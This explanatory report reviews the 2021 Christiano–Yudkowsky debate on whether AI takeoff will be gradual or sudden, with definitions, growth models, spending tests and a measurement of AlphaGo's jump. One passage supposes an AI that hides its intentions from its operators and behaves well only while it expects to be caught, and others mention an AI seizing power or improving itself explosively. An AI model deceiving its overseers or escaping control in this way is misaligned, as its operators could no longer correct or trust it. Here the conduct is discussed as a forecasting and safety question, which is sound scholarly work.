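# Smooth Trends or Sudden Jumps: What AI Progress Since 2022 Says About Takeoff Views

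## The dispute over how AI progress would look

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who worry about advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about how fast this will happen and what the world will look like just before it. Some expect a run-up of several years in which weaker but still very capable AI systems earn enormous sums and visibly change the economy. Others think there may be no such run-up. AI could still be a small part of an economy growing at its usual rate when somebody crosses a threshold, and the decisive change would then come too fast for anyone to respond.

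The best-known version of this argument took place in the autumn of 2021, between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano holds the gradualist view that slightly weaker systems with nearly the same effects will precede any very powerful AI, so value and impact build up over years. Yudkowsky holds what this report calls the pessimist view, that crossing a threshold in generality, or in an AI's ability to improve itself, can bring sudden and fatal change with little economic warning. The label refers only to his view of takeoff, since many people are pessimistic about AI for other reasons. Both men thought the ordinary history of technology supported their view. They were arguing a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither could have fitted his view to what has happened since.

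### From the 2008 debate to the 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment when the change happened. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

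Hanson also thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, and Christiano later took up the gradualist case. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" rests on two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one will have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. Yudkowsky can accept the first premise but rejects the second, and most of his 2021 discussion with Christiano was about that disagreement.

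Yudkowsky often treated Christiano's essay as a revival of Hanson's argument, but evidence against Hanson doesn't necessarily count against Christiano. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each domain, so GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many things passably, was evidence against his view. Christiano already assumed there would be models like this, and expected them to become steadily more useful as developers scaled them up.

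The conversations took place on Discord, a chat service, from 5 September to late November, beginning with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began their part on 14 September. Yudkowsky first commented on "Takeoff Speeds" paragraph by paragraph, and Christiano then joined him for a live argument. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, 2021). Cotra spent much of her time trying to turn the disagreement into something the two men could bet on. Shulman argued on Christiano's side about economics and the history of technology.

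Christiano, Cotra and Shulman did not form their views independently, though. When Yudkowsky asked how independent their opinions were, Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" at Open Philanthropy. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said that the economic estimates were his own work, and that Christiano had heard some of the points about brain evolution from him and come up with others himself.

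MIRI published the logs almost unedited, with an index that summarizes each side in a few lines (MIRI, 2021). In that summary, Christiano thinks the world already has the essential technology and only needs to scale it up, with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build general AI, and that when somebody finds out, it will come as a surprise and advance very quickly. These summaries are MIRI's, and Yudkowsky works there. In a preface to the first transcript (Ngo and Yudkowsky), he asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" rather than call something his "main" argument, because what he said depended heavily on where the other person was stuck. The request is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to test, because there is no single official statement of it to compare with the record.

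### What "slow" means

Christiano officially defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

The word "complete" matters because the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If world output rises from 100 to 200 over four years and then reaches 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows at 3% a year for four years, to about 113, and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. Output in the second case also doubles over the four years ending with year five, but that period includes the one-year doubling.

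Christiano's slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes sustained growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which set the usual vocabulary, Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Accelerations too abrupt to count as slow under Christiano's definition are also rare in history. For *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one at most four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000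 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It found none since, so the Industrial Revolution was slow by this measure.

Christiano favored slow takeoff, but Alexander reports that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Shulman sided with Christiano even though he thought broadly human-level AI would lead within a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace. He did so because he expected AI to produce a great deal of economic value before then.

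Yudkowsky objected to the essay's heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The reasoning behind it was that if weak AI is already useful, AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky pointed out that this holds only when one counts from the arrival of superintelligence. Counting from 2021, people who expected a slow takeoff mostly expected the big effects later than he did. He was right about that, and it matters for scoring the debate, because AI arriving earlier than most people expected is evidence about dates but by itself is little evidence about whether progress is smooth or sudden.

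The word "continuous" causes as much trouble as "slow", because continuous progress can still be very fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with each point hardly higher than the one a millimetre away, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. Christiano talked about AI research speeding up through doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. If that series continued, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would fit inside two years without any jump in the curve. The last five, a 32-fold gain, would take about three weeks.

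A jump is a sudden gain on some measure, equal to several years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, without a single large step. Usage varies. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden step in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, and calls growth that steepens along one unbroken trend "continuous, but fast". The distinction matters because a gradualist may have expected a change of slope that looks alarming on a chart.

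Cotra came closest to identifying what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. She noticed that Yudkowsky had said AI could take anywhere from two hours to two years to go from below human level to far above it, and that Christiano also expected roughly two years. So they couldn't be disagreeing only about how long takeoff would last. In the exchange of 20–21 September, the three restated the disagreement in terms of "foom", Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself explosively. They all accepted that an AI able to foom in two years would exist before one able to foom in two hours. Christiano thought it would come years before, because the time needed to foom was "just a nice graph", perhaps halving each year. Taken literally, that rate would put the two systems about thirteen years apart. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a smooth trend. He thought a system might go from never fooming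 to fooming quickly, with nothing useful in between.

### Three curves that the debate runs together

In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky conceded that if the "tech curve, the cognition curve, or the environment curve" had no unsmooth parts, it should be possible to make a lot of money with a more primitive version of any technology that could take over the world. He thought they did have unsmooth parts. The first curve is what developers put in (computing power, data, money and ideas), the second is what the resulting system can do, and the third is the effect on the world.

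A driverless car's training data, skill and effect on the world can grow in different patterns. A company could add training data at an even pace, and the share of road situations its car can handle could rise just as evenly to 99%. Yudkowsky called such a car "economically almost worthless", since somebody still has to sit behind the wheel. Once the car can handle the last 1%, the driver can get out, and the effect on the world jumps although the skill did not. Alternatively, the data could grow evenly while the car goes, in one year, from managing a car park to managing any road in the country. The skill would then have jumped, but if regulators approved the car one city at a time over fifteen years, its effect on the world would grow gradually.

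Regulation, slow adoption and institutional resistance are forms of deployment friction, which can hide AI progress as well as smooth it. For this reason, Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the speed of capabilities from the speed of impact in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He notes that either can be faster than the other. If bottlenecks take decades to clear, a fast rise in capability produces a slow rise in impact. If regulation blocks nearly all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system takes power by force, the impact is sudden even if capability grew smoothly. This second case is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

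Christiano and Yudkowsky also focus on different measures of progress. When they and Cotra resumed the argument on 22 September, Cotra illustrated the difference with the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. The flight is a sharp break in a plot of height flown, but for years it makes no difference to a plot of the cost of moving a passenger one mile, which many people were working to reduce. Christiano expects smooth progress on the second kind of measure, where money and effort are already concentrated. Yudkowsky answered that the Flyer flew when earlier machines hadn't, and that people alive at the time could not have predicted this from trends in the travel business.

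### Four terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmark scores belong to the second curve but cover only parts of it. Alexander recounts an exchange about an older benchmark that measures how well a language model predicts the words in a standard collection of text. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, observed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on it. Gwern Branwen, another commenter, replied that nobody could tell in advance from the scores that a model would be useful at one score and a toy at a slightly lower one. Yudkowsky called this sort of argument a shell game, in which someone points to a smooth underlying trend while abilities change abruptly. Christiano replied that he would gladly predict jobs done or dollars paid instead, if Yudkowsky would name the measure he cared about. It seems fair to judge Christiano by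 such measures, which is why this report looks at several kinds of evidence and not at benchmarks alone.

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if its revenue over the past twelve months was far lower. The figure tracks fast growth closely, but one unusually good month can inflate it. It covers only part of the third curve, because it measures what customers pay and not any benefit they get beyond the price.

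The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable an observation is on one view than on the other. Suppose there is an 80% chance on the gradualist view that sales of some AI product will grow steadily for five years, and a 40% chance on the pessimist view. If the growth happens, the ratio is two, and a reader who began at even odds should now favour the gradualist view two to one. If the chance were 80% on both views, the ratio would be one, and the same growth, however impressive, should not change anyone's odds.

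Christiano made this argument in 2021 without using the name. He expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, to rise along an unexciting curve, and he complained that Yudkowsky's attitude amounted to "who knows, could be anything". Christiano said that a person with that attitude should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. That is correct, but how much it counts against Yudkowsky depends on how much probability he withheld from the boring outcome, and he said repeatedly that his view allowed for useful precursors and profitable companies without requiring them. Yudkowsky also predicted that if they tried to bet on trends, each man would look up the existing trend, claim it as his own, and find nothing to bet on. Alexander's summary is that one of them thinks everything will grow steadily and the other thinks everything will grow steadily until we suddenly die,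 and that these views look alike until we are dead. Many likelihood ratios in this dispute will therefore be close to one.

### What depends on the answer

If progress is steady, researchers will be able to practise on similar but less dangerous AIs before anyone builds one that could end civilisation. Davidson expects work on these systems to be unusually valuable because they will be closer in structure and behaviour to the dangerous ones than anything available earlier. He also expects a slower takeoff to allow more time for clear evidence of danger to appear and for the technology to spread, making a single developer less likely to gain a decisive lead. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods have to be ready beforehand and work without trial and error.

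A gradual takeoff could still be dangerous. Christiano told Yudkowsky he thought the danger from misaligned AI was nearly independent of takeoff speed; speed affects how much of the preparation has to happen in advance. Alexander adds that in a gradual takeoff no one is in charge, so control is scattered among competing companies and governments. Warning also helps only if people act on it, and both sides had just seen a partial test of this in Covid. Yudkowsky saw drug regulators keep to their slow pace through the emergency, and expected governments to respond to AI the same way. Shulman had lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic, but had won another that vaccines would arrive faster than ever before.

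## What each side said would be seen before dangerous AI

Christiano based his expectations mostly on how money and effort shape a technology, while Yudkowsky based his on how minds work. This made it hard for them to find anything to bet on. Christiano offered to forecast almost any quantity Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky said his own more confident claims were about what happens once an AI is moving well past human ability, and that he knew little about the period before that.

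### Why Christiano expected steady progress

Christiano expected steady progress on the measures investors cared about, because he thought they would put huge sums into every technology that mattered for powerful AI long before anyone built a dangerous system. When only a few people work on a problem, a newcomer with a good idea and a decent budget can sometimes beat the best existing result by a wide margin. After thousands of people have spent years on it, the easy improvements are gone and most of those left are small.

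Christiano gave computer Go as an example of a problem that few people had worked on. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a large team on the problem, and within about five years its best program was some 3,200 points above the best of 2012. Christiano went through the figures with colleagues and first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten. He attributed the jump to the work passing from individual programmers to a big company. He thought that by 2021 deep learning (the method behind nearly all modern AI) already looked like an ordinary growing industry, with fewer big surprises as it grew.

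Christiano guessed in his discussion with Yudkowsky that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the annual total to reach trillions before takeoff. He thought it would be difficult, though not impossible, for anyone to pull far ahead of rivals spending that much. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from having spent $100 billion in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

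He used the same reasoning to judge how large a commercial surprise to expect. If people spent $1 billion a year developing something, he would not be very surprised to see it go from no profit to $1 billion a year, but he would be surprised if it brought in $100 billion a year. For any given line of work, he expected AI to become gradually more useful until its output was comparable with people's, and thought its impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He expected programmers to have bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and thought these would speed up coding a great deal before anything catastrophic happened.

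Christiano also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with AI tools at some point doubling the whole field's productivity. Yudkowsky asked whether this had to include the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said he meant the field's total output, including the effect of any real bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from ever doubling. He thought a hard takeoff very likely, however, if people refused to use AI for research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day changed their minds.

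He also thought the handover from human to AI researchers should be smooth, because slower AI systems should appear before faster ones. Suppose human researchers need a year to double the ability of AI. An AI that needs about a year should appear before one that can do it in ten seconds, and the slower AI would already have overtaken the humans by the time the faster one arrived. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could compare such speeds. He asked when, in prehistory, human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

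Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussions, may have put the gradualist case most clearly. He expects smooth progress on a measure only where people are working hard to improve it, and he trusts the trend more the harder and more steadily they work. Another participant offered to bet that the lifespan of mice will jump, because the diseases of ageing may share a single cause. Shah doubted that one fix would solve everything, but added that a jump would be much less surprising anyway if hardly anybody is working on the problem.

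Shah also accepts that people should predict a jump when they know of a critical threshold, such as reaching orbit or starting a nuclear chain reaction. He thinks such thresholds are rare and that AI doesn't have one, and he considered this the biggest difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

His condition about effort makes the gradualist view more plausible but also harder to refute, because after any jump a defender can say that too few people had been working on the problem. To apply the condition fairly, someone has to estimate the effort before seeing the result.

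### Why Yudkowsky expected a threshold

Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the technology needn't have even 10% of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

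Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees. Natural selection changes brains by adding a few genes at a time, and for most of prehistory it favored skills like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people. It never favored skill in metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet people with much the same brains could learn both and build power plants. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small change in a mind's design can open up many unrelated fields at once. He called the source of this ability the core of generality. If evolution could produce it by accident, he argued, AI developers could too, perhaps before less general AI had time to spread through the economy.

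Christiano replied that evolution had not selected animals for usefulness. AI developers do want useful systems, so if generality is valuable, they will build weak and clumsy versions of it early and then improve them. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently from brains, not that it would develop smoothly. He accepted that the training methods of 2021 were following a somewhat smoother path than evolution had, since GPT-3 had acquired broad but shallow generality.

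Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about human evolution. Christiano thought chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals, and that people differ from them mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky's firmest claim was about elephants and large dinosaurs. They could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could, but they never became generally intelligent, so he inferred that our ancestors had better algorithms. He expected many further changes after the split with chimpanzees, but said his model didn't require a major innovation there in the same way.

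Cotra then asked, in Shulman and Yudkowsky, why the matching change in AI should still lie in the future if the crucial change in brains came so early. She suggested that it could have come decades ago, with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard way of training them. The evolutionary evidence doesn't rule this out. If she is right, developers are already in the long period of scaling up and routine improvement that Christiano described.

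Yudkowsky's second argument is about feedback. Christiano had written in his essay that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days rather than five years, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A small difference in a reaction's multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last, can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If two almost identical piles of uranium, with factors of 0.999 and 1.001, each start with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 neutrons left and the second has about 22 billion.

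A reader of the log objected that the comparison mixes up two quantities. In a nuclear pile, the number of neutrons grows explosively, but the amount of fuel, which sets the multiplication factor, does not. An AI that redesigns itself would be changing its own multiplication factor. It could cross the critical range slowly if each redesign added little, or quickly if each added a lot, and we can't infer from nuclear physics which to expect.

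An AI's behavior can also change abruptly because its situation changes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. An AI certain it could hide everything would no longer have that reason. A small gain in ability could therefore end the good behavior, which is all the operators would have seen until then.

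He also doubted that investors would fund the right projects. Companies were already spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, its first champion Go program, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's computers was building anything like it. The first atomic pile was likewise a small part of military research. He argued that even with a trillion dollars going into AI, the dangerous system could come from an odd prototype outside the main effort. He connected this to investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", valuable truths that hardly anyone knows yet, and said Christiano was assuming a world without any.

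Christiano agreed, with some reservations about the wording, that he expected the first world-ending AI system to be a clear example of a technology already earning trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky could imagine that too, but thought a departure from the popular approach would better match the history he knew.

### A simple growth model

A commenter on one of the logs complained that the two men kept arguing about whether change would be continuous or discrete, when one equation can describe both. Let *x* be the quality of AI, and suppose that

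dx/dt = a + bx.

Here *a* is the rate at which people improve AI, and *bx* is the rate at which AI improves itself. Starting from zero, the solution is

x(t) = (a/b)(e^(bt) − 1).

Suppose people add one unit of quality a year, so *a* is 1, and *b* is 0.1. After a year, *x* is 1.05, compared with 1.00 from human work alone, too small a difference to notice. After about seven years *x* reaches 10, when AI contributes as much to progress as people do. After 50 years it is about 1,470, while people alone would have reached 50. The curve is nearly straight at first and becomes exponential without a break.

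The model supports Christiano on the handover from people to AI. When AI begins to contribute more than people, progress is only twice as fast as with people alone, and it takes years to become drastically faster. But Yudkowsky can point out that the curve steepens without any new invention, so a straight line drawn through the first few years would be off by a factor of nearly thirty at the end. A long run of steady progress is therefore weak evidence about what comes later, even when the underlying process is smooth.

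The commenter didn't think this was an adequate model of AI, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky would accept it as it stands. In the long run its doubling time is constant, at about seven years with these numbers, but Christiano said he expects each doubling to take less time than the one before. Yudkowsky's view requires a threshold, and the equation has none because *b* is above zero from the start. In a nuclear pile, by contrast, growth depends on the multiplication factor minus one, which changes from negative to positive at the threshold.

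The equation also summarizes their disagreement over "foom". Christiano in effect expects *b* to start tiny and grow, while Yudkowsky expects it to go from zero to a large value with little in between.

They differed in the same way about actual models. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would ever improve itself explosively, even with a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, which he thought would just keep producing web pages. But he expected a future GPT-5 could do it if somebody asked, though very slowly.

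### Friction, and why revenue stopped being a clean test

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay near its usual trend, and in his comments on Christiano's essay he described it growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. World output combines so many products, each with its own bottlenecks, that a big improvement in one stage of production hardly changes the total.

He put even more weight on regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Laws that prevent people from building houses would also prevent AIs from building them. He contrasted Bitcoin with e-gold, an earlier digital currency that had run into legal trouble. A slightly better e-gold would also have been illegal, and it took something as clever as Bitcoin to get around the rules. Similarly,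 he argued, only an AI able to overpower or bypass governments could transform the economy, and by then it would be too late to learn anything from economic statistics.

Cotra objected that enormous gains could come from industries that regulators mostly leave alone and consumers rarely see, such as chip design and logistics. Google was already using AI to divide work among its own AI chips. Shulman made the same argument industry by industry. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that if AI came to be used in every stage of chipmaking and output of computing power quadrupled, that would start to look like part of an intelligence explosion, even if world output rose by only 10%.

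Near the end of the first night's argument, Christiano realized that the friction argument made it harder to find a bet. He had assumed that if a world-ending AI could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. But Yudkowsky didn't expect such products, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold them back. Revenue had been the only general way to measure whether an advance mattered to many people. Without it, whenever one of them pointed to a jump, the other could reply that nobody had cared much about that task.

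Yudkowsky confirmed this and added that the dangerous system would itself be special, as the first to find the core of generality or to pass the critical multiplication factor. Steady revenue no longer separates the two views well. Christiano expected it because he thought AI would improve steadily, but on Yudkowsky's view, regulators and slow customers could smooth out the income even if AI improved in jumps.

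However, the friction argument is much weaker for software than for medicine or housing. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex, whose revenue Christiano expected to double every year from a small start. Yudkowsky worried instead that competition would keep prices down, so sellers' income would understate the product's usefulness. Revenue from coding tools is therefore better evidence than world output, though it still doesn't measure ability directly.

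Spending on AI turned out to be a more promising test. Yudkowsky said that observers should start to lean weakly towards Christiano once spending on single AI projects passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be twenty times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, which is one of the few likelihood ratios either man stated. Christiano also estimated about $10 trillion, but he did so after reading Yudkowsky's figure, and he meant the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centers. He thought $100 billion was only slightly too high for the largest single model. Anyone scoring this prediction has to decide whether to count spending on single models, single projects or the whole effort.

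### Did Yudkowsky predict jumps everywhere?

In a comment under the first log, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Christiano were both likely to extrapolate straight lines for as long as such lines were available. He also told Shulman that his view "permits but does not mandate" strange and powerful uses of AI in the last couple of years. The common summary of the dispute, that Christiano expects smooth progress and Yudkowsky expects jumps everywhere, is therefore wrong for the near term.

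In the log of 22 September he also strongly agreed that the existence of a core algorithm for generality would be no reason to expect more sudden changes in other technologies, such as the length of bridges or the size of ships. He was discussing ships only to try to find out why Christiano and Shulman reasoned as they did.

Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky expected AI technology to advance in bigger jumps than Christiano did, because their estimates of how long takeoff would last overlapped so much. She suspected that they disagreed more about how much impact earlier systems would have.

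Still, the common summary is partly true. Yudkowsky said he might like to buy insurance against a whole portfolio of trends breaking upward, if Christiano would sell it cheaply, though he couldn't say which ones would break. Shulman suggested that sharp breaks in the error curves for programming and mathematics would be a sign of Yudkowsky's world, and Yudkowsky agreed that they were much more likely on his view. He expected them to become more likely as the end approached, but wasn't forecasting any within three years. Many jumps in well-funded areas would therefore support his view, but a few smooth years would be only slight evidence against it.

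Yudkowsky also treated individual results from before dangerous AI as evidence. He and Christiano resumed their argument on 3 November, after reports that a program called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same area. Shah's condition covers this kind of case, a jump where people had been trying hard.

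He also called GPT-3's success noticeable evidence for Christiano and for Dario Amodei, who had worked on it at OpenAI, because they had predicted more specifically than he had that scaling would work. But he warned that people who bet on trends collect small gains while the trend lasts and take a large loss when it stops. He wouldn't have been very surprised if GPT-4 had scored in line with the graphs but seemed little smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected the scores and people's impressions to keep improving together.

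### Whether anything could settle the argument early

In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shah tried to restate the dispute in terms both sides could accept. He wrote that both sides use trends for a first answer and need judgment to choose the trend. One person might extrapolate growth of 3% a year, while another might extrapolate the long historical tendency of growth to speed up. Both sides also accept that a trend can change when whatever drives it changes.

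Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI has one underlying driver of its impact. Yudkowsky believes in something like general cognition, which goes from absent to human level or above with nothing in between. In Shah's account of Christiano's view, an AI gains more general rules of thumb over time, and its impact rises with them. If this is how they disagree, Shah concluded, no bet between them can resolve before the end, because they agree on nearly everything until general cognition appears.

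This goes slightly too far. As another reader pointed out, Yudkowsky expects a sudden transition partly because he believes discoveries often bring sudden improvements. That belief has implications people can check now, though they are weaker than his prediction about the core of generality. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually recorded different odds on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster in each new field.

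More often their attempts failed. Yudkowsky thought language models would overcome GPT-3's lack of real understanding only after a large change in their design, while Christiano thought bigger models with modest changes would be enough. Christiano listed several possible changes and asked which ones counted as large. Yudkowsky counted enough of them that, by Christiano's estimate, the field was already making more than one large change a year. This left them with no disagreement to bet on until they asked how much each change would improve the models.

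Christiano was willing to accept that they might disagree only about the end. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim that his own worldview had made great predictions or that the opposing one had made bad ones. He was responding to Yudkowsky's repeated remarks that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano.

I think Christiano's point about credit is correct, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's view less likely to be true. A theory can be right about a threshold that nobody has reached even if it yields no distinctive predictions about the years before it, but its supporters can't then claim credit for those years. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano didn't need an opponent to earn credit, and could publish his view of the next five years and see how accurate it was.

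When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him think the world was not as he expected, Christiano mentioned low growth of AI overall, though Yudkowsky's view didn't require it. He also mentioned AI that looked very smart but added little value, and large breaks in the relation between model size and performance. Yudkowsky said that a company preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels, would clearly show that the world was as Christiano expected.

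Christiano also didn't expect world output to go through a four-year doubling only after the arrival of automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input, though he allowed that they might appear early in that doubling. This is one of his sharpest predictions, because it would count against him if such researchers appeared while the economy was still growing normally. Neither man expected AI to pass a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person, before the world had changed drastically, so an early pass would be evidence against both of them.

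| Observation | Expected by | How firmly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress on measures that many people work to improve | Christiano and Shah; Yudkowsky by default in the near term | Firmly by Christiano; loosely by Yudkowsky | Repeated jumps in areas where effort was already high |
| Rising value of AI in many industries | Christiano | Firmly | Low growth of AI overall, or very capable AI that earns little |
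| AI speeding up AI research by degrees | Christiano | Firmly | A leap from little help to full automation |
| No automated researchers able to do 2020's experiments unaided until world output is doubling within four years | Christiano | Fairly firmly, but offhand | Such researchers in an economy growing at its usual rate |
| World output near its trend until the end | Yudkowsky | Strongly, but not as a necessity | Growth of 10% in a year that clearly comes from AI |
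| Total spending on building transformative AI of around $10 trillion | Christiano | As a rough estimate | Transformative AI after far less spending |
| A large design change before language models lose GPT-3's lack of understanding | Yudkowsky | Moderately | Bigger models with minor changes proving sufficient |
| More upward breaks in trends, especially near the end | Yudkowsky | Weakly; he could not say where | A long run of smooth trends, though only slightly |
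| A quick passage from no self-improvement to explosive self-improvement | Yudkowsky | Firmly | AI that improves itself unaided but slowly for years |
| No pass of a demanding Turing test before drastic change | Both | Fairly firmly | An early pass, which would count against both |

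## How jumps are measured and how often past technologies made them

Christiano expected few jumps in fields where many people were already working hard, so such jumps are worth counting. But he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as a jump. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo a clear example, while Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating its size. To compare AlphaGo with other advances, they needed a unit for measuring the size of a jump.

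### Counting in years

AI Impacts measures jumps in years. Its researchers work out how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the new gain, then subtract the time that really passed:

jump size = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and now it reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so they came 95 years early. If the measure had reached only 610, in line with the old rate, the jump would be zero years.

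Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day also scores zero, however sudden the jump felt to people at the time.

The hard part is choosing the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity doubles from 100 to 200 in ten years, then reaches 1,600 a year later. If the earlier trend was linear, at 10 units a year, the last year's gain would have taken 140 years, so the jump is 139 years. If the trend was exponential, doubling every ten years, the same gain is three doublings and would have taken 30 years, so the jump is only 29 years.

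The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on how the earlier trend is modeled. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the growth of British warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studies technological trends, examined journeys around the world in *Discontinuous Progress*. He estimated that the switch from ships to aircraft was a jump of either 11 or 40.5 years, depending on whether he measured the travel time or its logarithm.

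A change of slope can also count as a jump, because AI Impacts generally accepts a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. Until then, it compares points on the steeper line with the old trend.

### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed Go on 21 September 2021. Christiano began by measuring progress in stones, the unit Go players use for differences in strength. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. Four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones better than those programs. That is at most a year ahead of the trend, and extra computing power during play accounted for one of those stones.

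DeepMind's best later system, AlphaGo Zero (which Christiano mostly called AlphaZero), was about eight stones stronger again. He estimated that it was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. About three of those stones came from computing power, and the rest put DeepMind five or six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit for measuring progress in Go. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if someone measured it in pawn handicaps. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had searched the past for a "hindsightful metric" that made a surprise look predictable. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points in DeepMind's conversion, and that his chart of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

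He then redid the sum in Elo, with DeepMind's gain of 3,200 points and the earlier rate of 200 a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years to account for better hardware during play. He also thought that ratings from games a system plays against itself exaggerate the gaps at the top of the scale. These adjustments gave him seven to nine years, before he settled on about ten. He added that he had understated how much of the gain came before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so his account of an early AlphaGo almost on trend was too simple.

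The final figure is still rough. The uncorrected jump would be about 8 years if Go programs had been gaining 250 Elo points a year, and about 16 years if they had been gaining 150. Yudkowsky's complaint about the unit was useful, since recalculating in Elo roughly doubled the estimate. But the chart was older than the event, so Christiano hadn't drawn the trend to fit it.

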